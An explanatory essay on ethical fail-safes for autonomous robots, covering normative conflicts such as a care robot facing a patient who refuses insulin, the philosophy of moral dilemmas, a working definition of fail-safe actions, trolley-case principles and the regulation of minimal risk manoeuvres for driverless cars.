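# Ethical fail-safes for autonomous robots, and what a robot should do when it has none

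## Robots, norms and the conflicts between them

An ethical fail-safe is an action or state, such as stopping, that is tolerable however a conflict between a robot's rules ought to be resolved. The term comes from engineering, where a fail-safe design brings a machine to a safe state when something fails. For example, a lift clamps itself to its rails if its cable snaps. An ethical fail-safe is for cases where a robot cannot satisfy every rule that applies to it, which can happen even when its motors and sensors work and it has read the scene correctly. If the robot has such a fail-safe, nobody needs to work out on the spot which rule matters more. Otherwise, someone has to decide beforehand or the robot has to decide while running.

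Older robots seldom raised the problem. *Engineering Moral Machines*, a report by Fisher, List and colleagues on a 2016 seminar, describes two ways manufacturers protected people from them. They ran some machines, such as factory arms and automated trains, in closed spaces, and built others, such as robotic floor cleaners, too weak to do much to their surroundings. But a driverless car or a robot that looks after someone at home shares space with people, can hurt them, and is subject to many norms at once. A norm is a rule from law, ethics or custom that states what the robot must, may or must not do.

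### How a robot chooses, and where norms come in

An autonomous robot typically works in a loop. Software turns its sensor measurements into an estimate of the situation, such as a person two metres ahead who is moving left. The robot predicts the result of each available action, chooses one and carries it out. The loop repeats many times a second for steering, and far more slowly for a decision such as whether to wake a patient.

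Norms can enter at the selection step as constraints or as scores. With constraints, the robot rules out any candidate action that breaks a rule. With scores, each action earns or loses points for its predicted effects, and the robot takes the action with the highest expected total. The two designs behave very differently when norms conflict. Constraints may rule out every action, including doing nothing, and leave the robot with no options. A scoring robot always has at least one action with the highest score, so it never gets stuck in that way. But it may act without detecting a serious conflict, because whoever set the points has already fixed how much of one value makes up for a loss of another.

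Designers must also choose how the robot stores a norm. In a symbolic representation, the norm is an explicit statement that a person can read, such as "if the patient refuses, do not inject". In a sub-symbolic representation, it is spread across the numerical weights of a trained network. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis et al., 2017) divides machine ethics roughly this way, into symbolic methods and what it calls soft ones. The advantage of symbolic norms is that engineers can, at least in principle, prove before deployment that the reasoning works as intended. But something must turn the continuous signals from a camera and microphone into the discrete proposition "the patient refuses" before the rule can apply. There are many ways to do that, and each fixes one narrow reading of a word that people use loosely. Turning one's head away, for example, might count as a refusal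 under one reading but not another.

Training avoids the need for a complete written theory of morality, but Fisher and colleagues point out that it needs a large set of example judgments, on which even moral philosophers disagree, and that the resulting system may be unable to explain its choices. Learned norms can also be symbolic. Charisi and colleagues describe a 2014 system by Anderson and Anderson that extracted an explicit rule, which people could read, from cases of ethical dilemmas. Each case paired two actions, one more ethical than the other, and used whole numbers to rate how far each involved harm, benefit or respect for autonomy.

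### A patient who refuses medicine

*Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the whole loop with a hypothetical case. A care robot lives with a patient and must give them medicine on time. When a timer goes off, the robot registers the alert, identifies it as a medication reminder and tells the patient, who refuses. The robot must then diagnose the situation, which depends on what the medicine is. Insulin is critical for a patient with diabetes, whose health may suffer badly without it, while skipping a vitamin tablet does no significant harm in the short term. The robot then predicts the consequences of giving way and of insisting, compares them with its goal, selects an option and carries it out.

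The robot should respect the patient's autonomy and prevent harm. It does both on evenings when the patient says yes, but a refusal creates what Townsend and colleagues call a normative conflict, in which the robot ought to perform each of two actions and cannot perform both. They decline to say which choice is correct, but in their scheme people make that moral choice in advance and write it down as default rules with exceptions, and the robot only executes it.

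### Four kinds of conflict

Some conflicts exist only because the robot lacks a fact. Suppose a nurse gave a patient insulin an hour ago and did not log it. When the patient refuses another dose, the robot believes it faces a grave conflict over a critical drug, but the patient is right. If the robot knew about the earlier dose, it would have no duty to give another. In other cases the norms do clash and one overrides the other, but the robot cannot tell which, perhaps because the label on the packet is unreadable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* classes this kind of case as an epistemic conflict, as opposed to an ontological one, in which neither requirement overrides the other however much the agent knows. Better sensors help with missing facts, but not when a robot has all the facts and doesn't know how to weigh them.

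In other conflicts, one norm clearly overrides the other. In Plato's example, the owner of a borrowed weapon has since gone mad, and the duty to protect people from harm overrides the duty to return what one has borrowed. W. D. Ross introduced the standard term "prima facie duty" in *The Right and the Good* (1930) for a duty that settles what to do unless a weightier duty opposes it in the situation. Keeping a promise and preventing harm are both prima facie duties. When they conflict, what the agent ought to do, all things considered, depends on which is weightier in that case. The vitamin tablet is a conflict of this kind, since hardly anyone would want a robot to force a supplement on an unwilling adult.

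Ross denied that either keeping promises or preventing harm always comes first, because the harm may be slight and the promise important. Townsend and colleagues find the same problem in engineering, where even "do no harm" cannot safely rank above autonomy in every case, since the harm may be negligible and the intrusion grave. Charisi and colleagues describe a system that Dennis and others built in 2016 on a version of Ross's theory. It chooses the least unethical action according to a total order of principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property". Unless that order changes with the context, the system leaves out the dependence on context that makes Ross's theory hard to program.

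Ranking norms does not help when a single norm requires two incompatible actions, because a norm cannot override itself. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp tells a mother to choose which of her two children will live; if she refuses, both die. The norm of saving one's child applies equally to both. Greenspan (1983) retells Ruth Barcan Marcus's example of a doctor who can save only one of two patients in equal need. A robot would face a similar conflict if two residents of a care home fell in separate rooms and both needed help at once. Whether the rescuer does wrong in such a case depends on what the rescuer owed. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) denies that choosing among equally needy people is a genuine dilemma when none of them has a particular claim on one's help. That reasoning covers a passer-by, but it applies less easily to a lifeguard,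 or to the operator of a care robot that has taken on both residents.

The last kind of conflict is between claims that have no common measure. According to *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas*, Thomas Nagel argued that values have separate sources which people cannot always compare, so some conflicts between them may have no resolution. The usual illustration is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, whose brother died in the German offensive of 1940. The student can either join the Free French forces or stay with his mother, who has no other consolation.

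This differs from a tie, which a slight improvement to one side would settle. If the two fallen residents are equally hurt and one of them then turns out to be bleeding, the robot should go to that one. But if the student learns that his mother would be a little lonelier than he thought, he is still stuck. The refused insulin may be like the student's case, at least when the patient is competent and understands the risk, because a slightly higher chance of harm does not obviously justify overriding the refusal.

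### The contradiction

Ties and incomparable claims are the candidates for moral dilemmas. A moral dilemma is a normative conflict in which neither norm overrides the other, so every available action is wrong in some respect. Many philosophers have held that, strictly speaking, an agent never faces a situation in which every available action is wrong. McConnell (1978) sets out their best-known argument in seven lines in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*. Let A be "get the insulin into the patient tonight", let B be "do nothing to the patient against the patient's will", and let O mean "the robot ought to".

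1. O(A).
2. O(B).
3. The robot cannot do both A and B.
4. If O(A and B), then the robot can do both A and B. (Ought implies can.)
5. If O(A) and O(B), then O(A and B). (Oughts combine; philosophers call this agglomeration.)
6. So O(A and B), from 1, 2 and 5.
7. So it is not the case that O(A and B), from 3 and 4.

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other. Lines 1 to 3 describe the dilemma and are consistent on their own. The contradiction arises from adding two principles that seem harmless, ought-implies-can and agglomeration. Avoiding it requires rejecting one of these principles or denying that lines 1 to 3 are ever true together. Line 3 deserves more scrutiny in practice than in the logic, because it may be true at eight o'clock and false at nine, when the patient has calmed down and agrees.

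In "Ethical Consistency" (1965), Bernard Williams gave up agglomeration and kept ought-implies-can. He observed that an agent who sees the conflict thinks that he ought to do each thing, not that he ought to do both, and that he can do each separately. Williams also insisted that the conflict comes from the world and not from logic. The patient could conceivably accept the insulin, and then the conflict would not arise.

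This solution also blocks inferences that a robot needs. In *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, Beirlaen (2011) discusses John Horty's example of Smith, who ought to fight in the army or do alternative service, and ought not to fight. The natural conclusion is that Smith ought to do alternative service, but reaching it requires combining the two oughts first. Similarly, a robot without agglomeration that was told to deliver a drug by injection or by pump, and told not to inject, could not conclude that it should use the pump. Beirlaen lets oughts combine only when the agent can fulfil them together, which restores the inference and still blocks line 6. This seems the right amount of agglomeration for a machine, though the robot has to know what is jointly possible before it knows what it ought to do.

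Bas van Fraassen's "Values and the Heart's Command" (1973) also rejected unrestricted agglomeration and sketched a replacement. For each largest set of the commands in force that an agent could obey together, the agent ought to do whatever obeying that set involves. Two clashing commands give two such sets, and so two oughts, but never an ought to do both. Van Fraassen suspected that the standard axioms carried an ethical bias, perhaps a utilitarian one, because they assume that what ought to be is always whatever is better on the whole. A robot that ranks its actions by a single score has that assumption built in. Horty's *Moral dilemmas and nonmonotonic logic* later connected van Fraassen's sketch to logics in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. Default rules with exceptions belong to this family of logics.

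Marcus (1980) disputed the charge that norms which can conflict are inconsistent. On Marcus's definition, a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which agents could obey all of them in all circumstances. The care robot's two norms easily meet this definition. For Marcus, ought-implies-can holds for each obligation separately, and for the pair it becomes a requirement to arrange things so that one's obligations do not conflict. The encyclopedia entry objects that the definition does not help an agent already facing a conflict, such as a defence lawyer who owes confidentiality to a client and candour to the court. That is fair, but for robots the requirement to prevent conflicts is the useful part of Marcus's view, because a designer has the chance to arrange things beforehand. Others, including E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg, rejected ought-implies-can instead.

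The objections to agglomeration do not affect a second derivation. If the robot ought to do B, and doing B rules out doing A, then it seems the robot ought not to do A. But it also ought to do A, so the same action is both obligatory and forbidden, which standard deontic logic (the logic of obligation) does not allow. Defenders of dilemmas commonly reply that an obligation to do B does not imply an obligation to do whatever B brings with it. McConnell, who wrote both the encyclopedia entry and the 1978 paper, judges the second derivation the stronger argument against dilemmas in the entry, though he is on the side that denies dilemmas exist. Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, also derives paradoxes with what he considers more secure foundations.

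### What the deniers say about the hard cases

Those who deny that dilemmas exist still have to explain the cases of Sophie and Sartre's student. McConnell gives part of the answer by comparing ethics with history or physics, where evidence may favour two incompatible hypotheses and nobody infers that neither is correct. Similarly, failing to know which duty prevails does not show that none does. People in these cases may feel guilty whichever way they choose, but McConnell replies that the situation warrants regret rather than guilt, and regret does not imply wrongdoing. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of an army medic who, to save a soldier's life, amputates his leg with too little anaesthetic. The medic will regret the pain but has done nothing wrong. For a robot, the feelings matter less than what anyone owes the patient afterwards, and both sides of the debate can agree on that.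 Ross, for example, thought that a person who rightly breaks a small promise to help someone in need should still make it up to the promisee.

Those who deny that moral dilemmas exist have another reply for perfect ties, which ignorance cannot explain. Brink accepts that some conflicts are insoluble, but holds that they leave the agent with only one obligation, which is to satisfy one claim or the other. On his view, Sophie ought to save one child or the other, and saving either fulfils her obligation. This reply is quite natural for two drowning strangers. Some defenders of dilemmas find it less convincing where every option is forbidden than where several are obligatory. The case of the refused insulin can be described either way, as two things the robot ought to do or as two things it must not do, which are to coerce a patient and to let one come to serious harm.

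Even if Brink is right, an obligation to satisfy one norm or the other rules out only the actions that fail both, such as restraining the patient and then spilling the dose. The robot still needs a way to choose among the remaining actions.

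## What an ethical fail-safe is, and when a robot has none

Before weighing one norm against another, a robot can look for an action that neither norm seriously forbids. Railway signals have long relied on a similar idea. In a track circuit, a weak electric current runs through the rails and holds up a relay, a switch that lets the signal show green. When a train arrives, its wheels divert the current, the relay drops under its own weight and the signal turns red. A broken rail, a flat battery or a cut wire also cuts off the current and turns the signal red. The circuit doesn't need to identify the fault, because red is the right signal for all of them.

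A railway signal can fail safely to red because a stationary train is usually safe. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent. If a flight computer fails at cruising height, the aircraft has to keep flying, so designers fit several computers and let the working ones take over. Engineers call such a design fail-operational, meaning that after a fault it keeps working, perhaps less well, until it can reach safety. A driverless car needs some of this too, since it must still steer and brake after a fault to reach a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state in which its trip can safely end. *Future Intelligent Autonomous Robots, Ethical by Design. Learning from Autonomous Cars Ethics* (2021) calls for a standardised process for moving from fail-safe to fail-operational architecture. The difference also matters in ethics, because the tolerable action in a normative conflict is often something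 the robot cannot do once it has shut itself down, such as lowering a patient onto a bed.

### Four conditions

Machine ethics has no established definition of an ethical fail-safe. The nearest usage is in the encyclopedia article *Machine ethics*, which describes "implicit ethical agents" as machines with a fail-safe or built-in virtue that steers them away from unethical outcomes. That would cover a floor cleaner too weak to hurt anyone, but it leaves open what a machine should do when two norms collide. The following is therefore a working definition. An action is an ethical fail-safe in a given situation if it meets four conditions:

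1. The robot can still carry it out, with the power, motors and space it has left.
2. The robot can begin it in the time left.
3. It violates no applicable norm by more than a threshold that someone has stated in advance.
4. The robot can choose it without first settling which norm prevails.

The first three resemble a chain of tests that Briggs and Scheutz devised for robots that receive orders. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) summarises the chain, in which the robot checks whether it knows how to do the task, is physically able to do it, can do it right now, is obliged to do it by its social role, and would violate any normative principle by doing it. The last test has a yes-or-no answer, which is fine for screening orders, but in a normative conflict every action violates some principle and so fails. A threshold lets the robot separate slight violations from serious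 ones.

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) defines a conflict as a situation in which no action conforms to every obligation that the situation triggers. To find a fail-safe, the robot also accepts actions that breach an obligation only slightly, and checks whether any action is now acceptable under every obligation. For example, when a patient refuses insulin, the duty to give it on time allows only injecting now, while the duty to respect the refusal allows only actions such as waiting or leaving, so no action conforms to both. But if a twenty-minute delay is a slight breach of the duty to give insulin on time, waiting twenty minutes becomes acceptable under both duties.

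The robot widens each collection separately, so it never has to compare a lapse in care with a lapse in respect. The thresholds bring the weighing back in, because calling twenty minutes slight is already a moral judgment, but it is an easier judgment to agree on. Two people who disagree about whether autonomy outranks health may both accept that twenty minutes makes little difference to either. What counts as a fail-safe still depends heavily on the threshold. At zero, no conflict ever has a fail-safe, and if the threshold is high enough, almost any action counts as one.

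The thresholds also have to cover more than injury. Under the British standard BS 8611, anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being is an ethical hazard, according to *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021). A care robot that freezes in the doorway while a patient is undressing has not reached a tolerable state, even though it has injured nobody.

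### One action for every situation, or one for each

The claim that a robot has a fail-safe can mean two different things:

- There is a single action that is tolerable in every situation the robot may meet.
- In every situation the robot may meet, there is some action that is tolerable there.

If one action is tolerable in every situation, then every situation has a tolerable action, but the reverse doesn't follow. A delivery robot might sometimes meet a toddler on the pavement and sometimes be on a level crossing with a train approaching. Stopping is tolerable on the pavement and disastrous on the crossing, and the reverse is true of driving on. Each place has a tolerable action, but no single action is tolerable in both. An emergency stop button makes sense only if stopping is tolerable in every situation.

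When a robot has no ethical fail-safe, it has to match its action to the situation, which it can do by reasoning at runtime. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) argues that static rules and fixed priorities cannot capture ethics in systems that adapt as they run, and proposes runtime reasoning within hard ethical limits. The level crossing example only partly supports this argument, because a designer who thinks of that case can write the rule "stop, unless you are on the rails". Runtime reasoning is most useful when there are too many such exceptions to list, or when nobody has thought of them.

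Whether a robot has a fail-safe also depends on what it can sense. Suppose fog hides the rails, so that the pavement and the crossing look the same. The robot now needs one action that is tolerable in both places, and there isn't one, even though with a clear view it would have a tolerable action in each. For any group of situations that a robot cannot tell apart, it needs a single action that is tolerable in all of them. A better sensor can therefore give a robot a fail-safe without giving it any new actions.

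No amount of reasoning or sensing helps a robot when the situation contains no tolerable action. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes an earlier framework for autonomous vehicles, with a formal proof that the software agent in charge never executes a plan it knows to be unethical unless it has no ethical plan to choose. In that case, the robot needs some other basis for choosing. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) points out that many ethical theories, especially consequentialist ones, rank the options, so engineers can check whether a robot takes the "least worst" one. This gives a robot with no fail-safe a way to choose, but the least bad option may still be terrible.

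### Five cases

Stopping is nearly always an ethical fail-safe for a robot vacuum cleaner. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a cleaner that decides not to clean because the noise would wake someone. The floor stays dirty until morning, which matters little. Bendel designed the vacuum cleaner LADYBIRD to spare beneficial insects (*LADYBIRD*). If such a machine stopped in front of one, it would leave only a few crumbs behind.

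However, even a vacuum cleaner can run out of harmless options. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) describes a simulated cleaner in a home where some messes can injure a person who enters the room. Removing one unit of dirt uses two units of charge, and a docked robot can only wait or undock. Suppose a dangerous mess has three units of dirt and the robot has four units of charge. It needs six to finish, so it must leave part of the mess while it recharges, and the person may walk in at any time. Returning to the dock is usually harmless, but in this case it may exceed the threshold.

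When a patient refuses medicine, the natural candidate for a fail-safe is to wait and ask again. The robot can wait all day if the medicine is a vitamin tablet, but the harm of a missed insulin dose grows with time, so waiting is then a fail-safe only for a while. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) lists a patient's refusal of life-saving treatment among everyday normative conflicts, and follows McConnell in holding that reasoning can typically resolve such conflicts. If that is right, much of the value of waiting is that it gives someone time to reason. But if the patient is still refusing when the time runs out, forcing the injection and letting serious harm happen may both exceed their thresholds.

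Suppose a care robot is moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair when the patient shouts at it to stop. If the robot stops, the patient hangs in its arms, possibly in pain, for as long as the motors and battery last, and letting go is worse. Lowering the patient onto the nearest surface usually meets all four conditions: the robot goes against the patient's demand for a few seconds, then stops handling the patient and leaves them safe. But this requires working arms and something to lower the patient onto. If the wheelchair has rolled away and an overheating motor can no longer carry the patient back to the bed, the robot may have no fail-safe left, and only a fail-operational design would have kept one available.

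A fast-moving car can lose its fail-safe in under a second. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car that can brake at 7 metres per second squared needs about 64 metres to stop (its speed squared divided by twice its braking rate). If it rounds a bend and a crashed van is blocking a tunnel 40 metres ahead, it will hit the van at about 66 km/h even under full braking. If people are standing on the verge, swerving would put them at risk.

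About eight-tenths of a second earlier, the car would have had room to stop. It would also have had room if it had approached the bend at less than about 85 km/h, ignoring any delay before the brakes act. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) distinguishes conflicts that arise from a particular starting state from those that arise from every possible starting state. The car's conflict is of the first kind, because a more cautious approach to the bend would have avoided that starting state. A robot that wants to keep a fail-safe therefore has to consider which situations it enters, as well as what it does in them.

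Finally, consider a drone that is losing power over a festival crowd and has twenty seconds of controlled flight left. It will fall on people immediately if it shuts down, or twenty seconds later if it hovers. If there is an empty private garden fifteen seconds away, landing there is a fail-safe, since almost anyone would consider trespass a slight violation. But if the garden is forty seconds away and no other clear ground is within reach, every option brings the drone down on the crowd. It would then have a tolerable action only if the drone itself were changed, for example by adding a parachute that made the impact mild enough.

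### The answer depends on the principle

These cases relied on judgments that most people share, such as that trespass matters less than injury. Moral theories conflict in harder cases, and software can be used to find where. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel's *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* presents a program library for Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents, or HERA. A user describes the available actions, what each would cause, and what the agent intends by each, and assigns whole numbers to how good or bad the actions and consequences are. The program then checks each action against a moral principle and reports whether the principle permits it and which of the principle's conditions it violates.

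One of their examples is a care robot whose job is to get an unmotivated man, Mr Smith, to exercise. The robot considers falsely telling him that it will go to the junkyard if it fails. The false belief counts as −1, good health as +5 and poor health as −5. Lying therefore totals 4 and refraining totals −5, so the utilitarian principle, which permits only the options with the highest total, requires the lie. The principle of double effect allows harm as a side effect but never as a means, so it forbids the lie, because the false belief is the means of getting Mr Smith to exercise. HERA also includes a Pareto principle, which rules out an option only if another is better in at least one respect and worse in none. It permits both lying and refraining.

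So whether keeping quiet is permissible depends on the principle and on how the programmer models inaction. The paper's summary table marks refraining as "not applicable" under double effect, because refraining has no direct consequences in the model, but the text says that refraining from the lie is permissible. This small inconsistency matters because doing nothing is the first fail-safe most people would suggest.

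Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, extend this kind of analysis to whole plans and work through the case that best shows how the principles differ. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. The agent can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. Each survivor counts as +1 and each death as −1, so pulling the lever scores 5 − 1 = 4 and doing nothing scores 1 − 5 = −4. The utilitarian principle therefore permits pulling the lever and forbids doing nothing. As with any scoring method, some option always has the highest score.

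A principle of doing no harm leads to the opposite result. In this version, a plan fails if it ends in harm that the agent could have prevented by skipping part of the plan. Pulling the lever fails, because without it the one person would have lived. Doing nothing always passes, because an empty plan has no part to skip. A ban on causing harm therefore can't, by itself, leave a robot without a permitted option.

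To get that result, the principle must also forbid harm through inaction. The paper's "Asimovian" principle, named after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, forbids any plan that ends in a harm another plan would have avoided. It therefore permits neither pulling the lever, which kills one person who would otherwise have lived, nor doing nothing, which kills five people who would have lived if the lever had been pulled.

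| Principle | Pull the lever | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Do no harm | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Asimovian | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The Asimovian principle forbids every option when the robot could avoid each of several harms but not all of them together. When there is only one harm to prevent, it usually permits at least one option. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* describes a demonstration in which a robot following Asimov's laws considers several points where it could intercept a person heading for danger, and it needs to reach only one of those points in time. But if two people head for danger in opposite directions and the robot can reach only one person, the principle forbids every plan it has.

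None of this gives the robot in the trolley case an ethical fail-safe. Pulling the lever is the best action on the utilitarian view but kills someone, and doing nothing is permissible under do-no-harm but lets five people die. In the HERA paper, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel suggest that more people may accept a plan that satisfies several principles, and that a robot whose principles disagree can hesitate and ask a human. This seems sensible, but an action that several principles permit isn't necessarily a fail-safe. In another of their examples, an overloaded boat will sink with all four people aboard unless the crew throws the biggest of them into the sea. Utilitarianism, double effect and the Pareto principle all permit this, since otherwise everyone drowns. The verdict may be defensible, but few people would call throwing someone overboard a safe default.

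Checking a plan against a principle also takes time, and the robot may have little. The 2019 paper proves that a computer can quickly check whether every action in a plan is acceptable in itself. Checking do-no-harm is co-NP-complete, because the program may have to consider every combination of steps the robot could skip. The utilitarian and Asimovian checks are PSPACE-complete, because they compare the plan with everything else the robot could have done. No known method for problems in these classes stays fast in every case as the problem grows. These are worst-case results, and a problem with two options is easy. But a robot with many possible plans could use up its remaining time on the check, which is another reason to prefer a fail-safe it can recognise without checking.

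### Do robots ever meet such cases?

Critics of trolley cases doubt that real robots face anything like them. They argue that a car can nearly always brake and can still manage the risk when braking is not enough. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, bases the objection on how the software is likely to work. Roff considers the partially observable Markov decision process the most promising model. The car cannot observe the exact state of the road, so it keeps a set of probabilities over the possible states. It chooses the action with the best expected long-run reward, observes what happens, updates the probabilities and chooses again. A trolley case, by contrast, offers a single choice with certain results. Roff thinks real driving will rarely produce a choice in which every option is wrong. Training a car for such choices would also take hundreds or thousands of examples, and somebody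 would first have to decide the right answer.

*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) reports a related argument by Johannes Himmelreich. He argues that a trolley-style dilemma is unlikely to arise when a car is going slowly enough to make a meaningful decision, and that a car going fast enough for one to arise probably lacks the control to decide who gets hurt.

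Noah Goodall, whom Keeling also counts among the critics, favours treating the problem as risk management. The car multiplies the severity of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each action and takes the one with the lowest total. Suppose braking in lane has a 20% chance of killing one person, and swerving onto the verge has a 5% chance of killing the one passenger. The expected deaths are 0.2 and 0.05, so the car swerves. Like other robots that score their options, this car can always choose an action. It also avoids gambles that strict rules can encourage, such as accelerating for a 1% chance of missing another vehicle when braking would lead to a gentle collision.

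Risk management also has moral problems. A car driving between a lorry and a small car could reduce the total expected harm by keeping closer to the small car, but over millions of journeys the drivers of small cars would bear extra risk that they never agreed to. A car that must hit one of two motorcyclists would hit the one wearing a helmet. Like the utilitarian principle in HERA, risk management always gives an answer, but that answer may not be a fail-safe, because the lowest total expected harm may still be far too high. A 5% chance of killing the passenger is the better option in the example, but nobody would accept it as a threshold for ordinary driving.

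Keeling replies to what he calls the "Not Going to Happen Argument". According to this argument, trolley cases concern dilemmas in which someone must come to harm, and automated vehicles will not face such dilemmas, so trolley cases are irrelevant to how we should design the vehicles. The usual response is to give a plausible dilemma. For example, a bus swerves into a car's lane on a two-lane bridge, and the car can either brake and hit the bus or swerve and hit the side of the bridge. Keeling mentions this case but doesn't rely on it. He grants for the sake of argument that such dilemmas never happen, but argues that the conclusion still doesn't follow without the further premise that a case is relevant only if vehicles will actually encounter it. He thinks that premise is false.

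His analogy is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas whose particles take up no space. No such gas exists, but the law helps us understand real ones. Similarly, an idealised case can show which features of an action matter morally. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. The car can brake and let the crash happen, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him and saving the crowd. If only harm mattered, the car would have to accelerate. Most of us would say it may brake, so the difference between causing and allowing harm seems to matter too, and can do so on an ordinary road.

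Keeling similarly argues that to assess risk, a car needs a probability for each outcome and a measure of how bad it is, and that trolley cases help to settle what that measure should include. I think this refutes the claim that trolley cases are irrelevant.

 It does not show that robots will ever find themselves without a fail-safe, since Keeling grants the opposite for the sake of argument.

The working definition makes that question easier to answer because it does not require outcomes to be certain. A situation lacks a fail-safe when every available action carries a risk above the threshold, which can be true for a car even when it is uncertain whether anyone will die. Roff is right that driving is a series of choices, and most of the time slowing down earlier keeps a tolerable action available. But Himmelreich's argument relies on the fact that a slow car can usually make itself harmless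 by stopping. The robot holding a patient in mid-lift also moves slowly and has full control of its arms, but stopping leaves the patient hanging, and the drone cannot brake at all.

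## Stopping or calling a person as the default

When something goes wrong, robots in use today mostly either stop or ask a person what to do. Engineers adopted both defaults to handle faults such as a dead sensor. They are appealing as ethical fail-safes because robots already have them and neither requires the robot to weigh one norm against another. However, a stopped robot can block an ambulance, and a person may take longer to answer than the robot can wait.

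### How a robot stops

The simplest default is the emergency stop, the red button on a yellow background found on most factory machines. Under the international standard ISO 13850, pressing the button overrides whatever the machine is doing. The button stays in, and after someone releases it, the machine needs a separate command to restart. The person pressing the button, not the machine, judges whether stopping is wise.

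IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, allows an emergency stop either to cut power to the motors at once or to use the power to brake them before cutting it. Braking under power is gentler on a patient the robot is lifting.

A driverless car at speed needs a longer procedure, the minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends in a minimal risk condition. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) defines this condition as a stopped state meant to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The definition comes from ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the ISO counterpart of J3016, which sets out the levels of driving automation used by the engineering society SAE. A Level 3 car drives itself but needs a person ready to take over, while a Level 4 car needs nobody as long as it stays within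 the conditions its makers designed it for.

The procedure starts with a trigger. ISO's examples are a failure in the car or its driving system, the risk of leaving those design conditions (when heavy snow begins, for example), and a Level 3 driver who ignores a request to take over. None of these is a conflict of norms, so none would start the manoeuvre in a fully working car that must choose between hitting a bus and hitting the side of a bridge. The standard does not cover how to detect triggers, because the industry has no agreed way to classify them.

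*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, requires a car performing this manoeuvre to slow to a standstill "in the safest possible place", given the traffic and the road. As adopted in 2022, it sets a target deceleration of no more than 4 metres per second squared, unless the failure is severe. At that rate, a car travelling at 50 km/h takes about 3.5 seconds and 24 metres to stop. The car must also warn its passengers and other road users, for instance with its hazard lights.

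ISO describes the aim as stopping in the safest achievable way, not the quickest. The simplest manoeuvres stop the car in its own lane, while more capable cars can reach the shoulder. Collision-avoidance systems keep running during the manoeuvre. The standard also lets the car break traffic rules to reduce risk, for example by stopping in a lane where stopping is illegal. People have therefore already resolved one normative conflict for the car by ranking crash risk above traffic law.

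In the final state, the car remains stationary. Under ISO's scheme, it cannot automatically return to normal driving once the manoeuvre has begun. The European rules let it leave this state only after a human operator or its own checks confirm that the cause of the manoeuvre is gone.

### Where a car may stop

A final state called "minimal risk" can still be unsafe. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) discusses whether a car that has stopped in a live traffic lane has reached a minimal risk condition. It may have if its driveshaft has snapped, since no driver could have done better. Stopping in the lane may also be the best the car can do if a collision with a deer has destroyed its sensors and it can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. But in that case the car could physically have reached the shoulder, and only its driving system prevented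 it.

The commentary therefore separates two conditions. The attainable condition is the best state the car can reach given everything that has gone wrong, including in its driving system. The expected condition is the state the car should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, regardless of any faults in its driving system. After the deer strike, the attainable condition is being stopped in the lane and the expected one is being stopped on the shoulder, so the driving system has failed even though the car reached the best state it could. Without this distinction, a maker could call any car Level 4 as long as it reliably stopped somewhere.

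Regulators have been fairly flexible about where a car can stop. UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), includes the car's own lane among the potential stopping areas. But it allows a system to operate above 60 km/h only if the system can change lanes during the stopping manoeuvre.

In June 2026 the UN approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. They require audited safety management and continuous monitoring after deployment (UN News, 2026). One part, a draft regulation on approving such vehicles, is not yet in force. The UN notified countries of the draft on 30 July, and it will be adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object (United Nations, 2026).

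According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary of proposed guidance, the new rules set out when a car must reach a "mitigated" risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. The possible end states range from stopping in lane to driving to the nearest parking space. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on reporting duties, points out that manufacturers need not report a car that reaches the condition in an unsafe place. The text doesn't define an unsafe place either. A regulator could therefore receive a report of every failed stop, but none of a car that stopped as intended and blocked the entrance to a fire station.

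### Doing harm and allowing it

Stopping seems morally neutral because a robot that isn't moving seems unable to hurt anyone. Philosophers draw a related distinction between doing harm and allowing it. On Philippa Foot's account, roughly, an agent does harm by starting or sustaining the sequence of events that leads to it, and allows harm by letting a sequence already under way run its course. In one of Foot's examples, a driver hurrying to save five people may go past one other person who needs rescuing, but may not run over one person who is trapped on the road. Five people live and one dies in both cases, but most people feel that the difference between them matters.

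James Rachels argued in "Active and Passive Euthanasia" (1975) that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself. In his example, Smith drowns a young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Jones enters the bathroom planning to do the same, sees the boy slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels thought that Jones behaved no better than Smith. A common reply is that the two men's motives are so bad that they overwhelm any other difference, and that the distinction may still matter in other cases.

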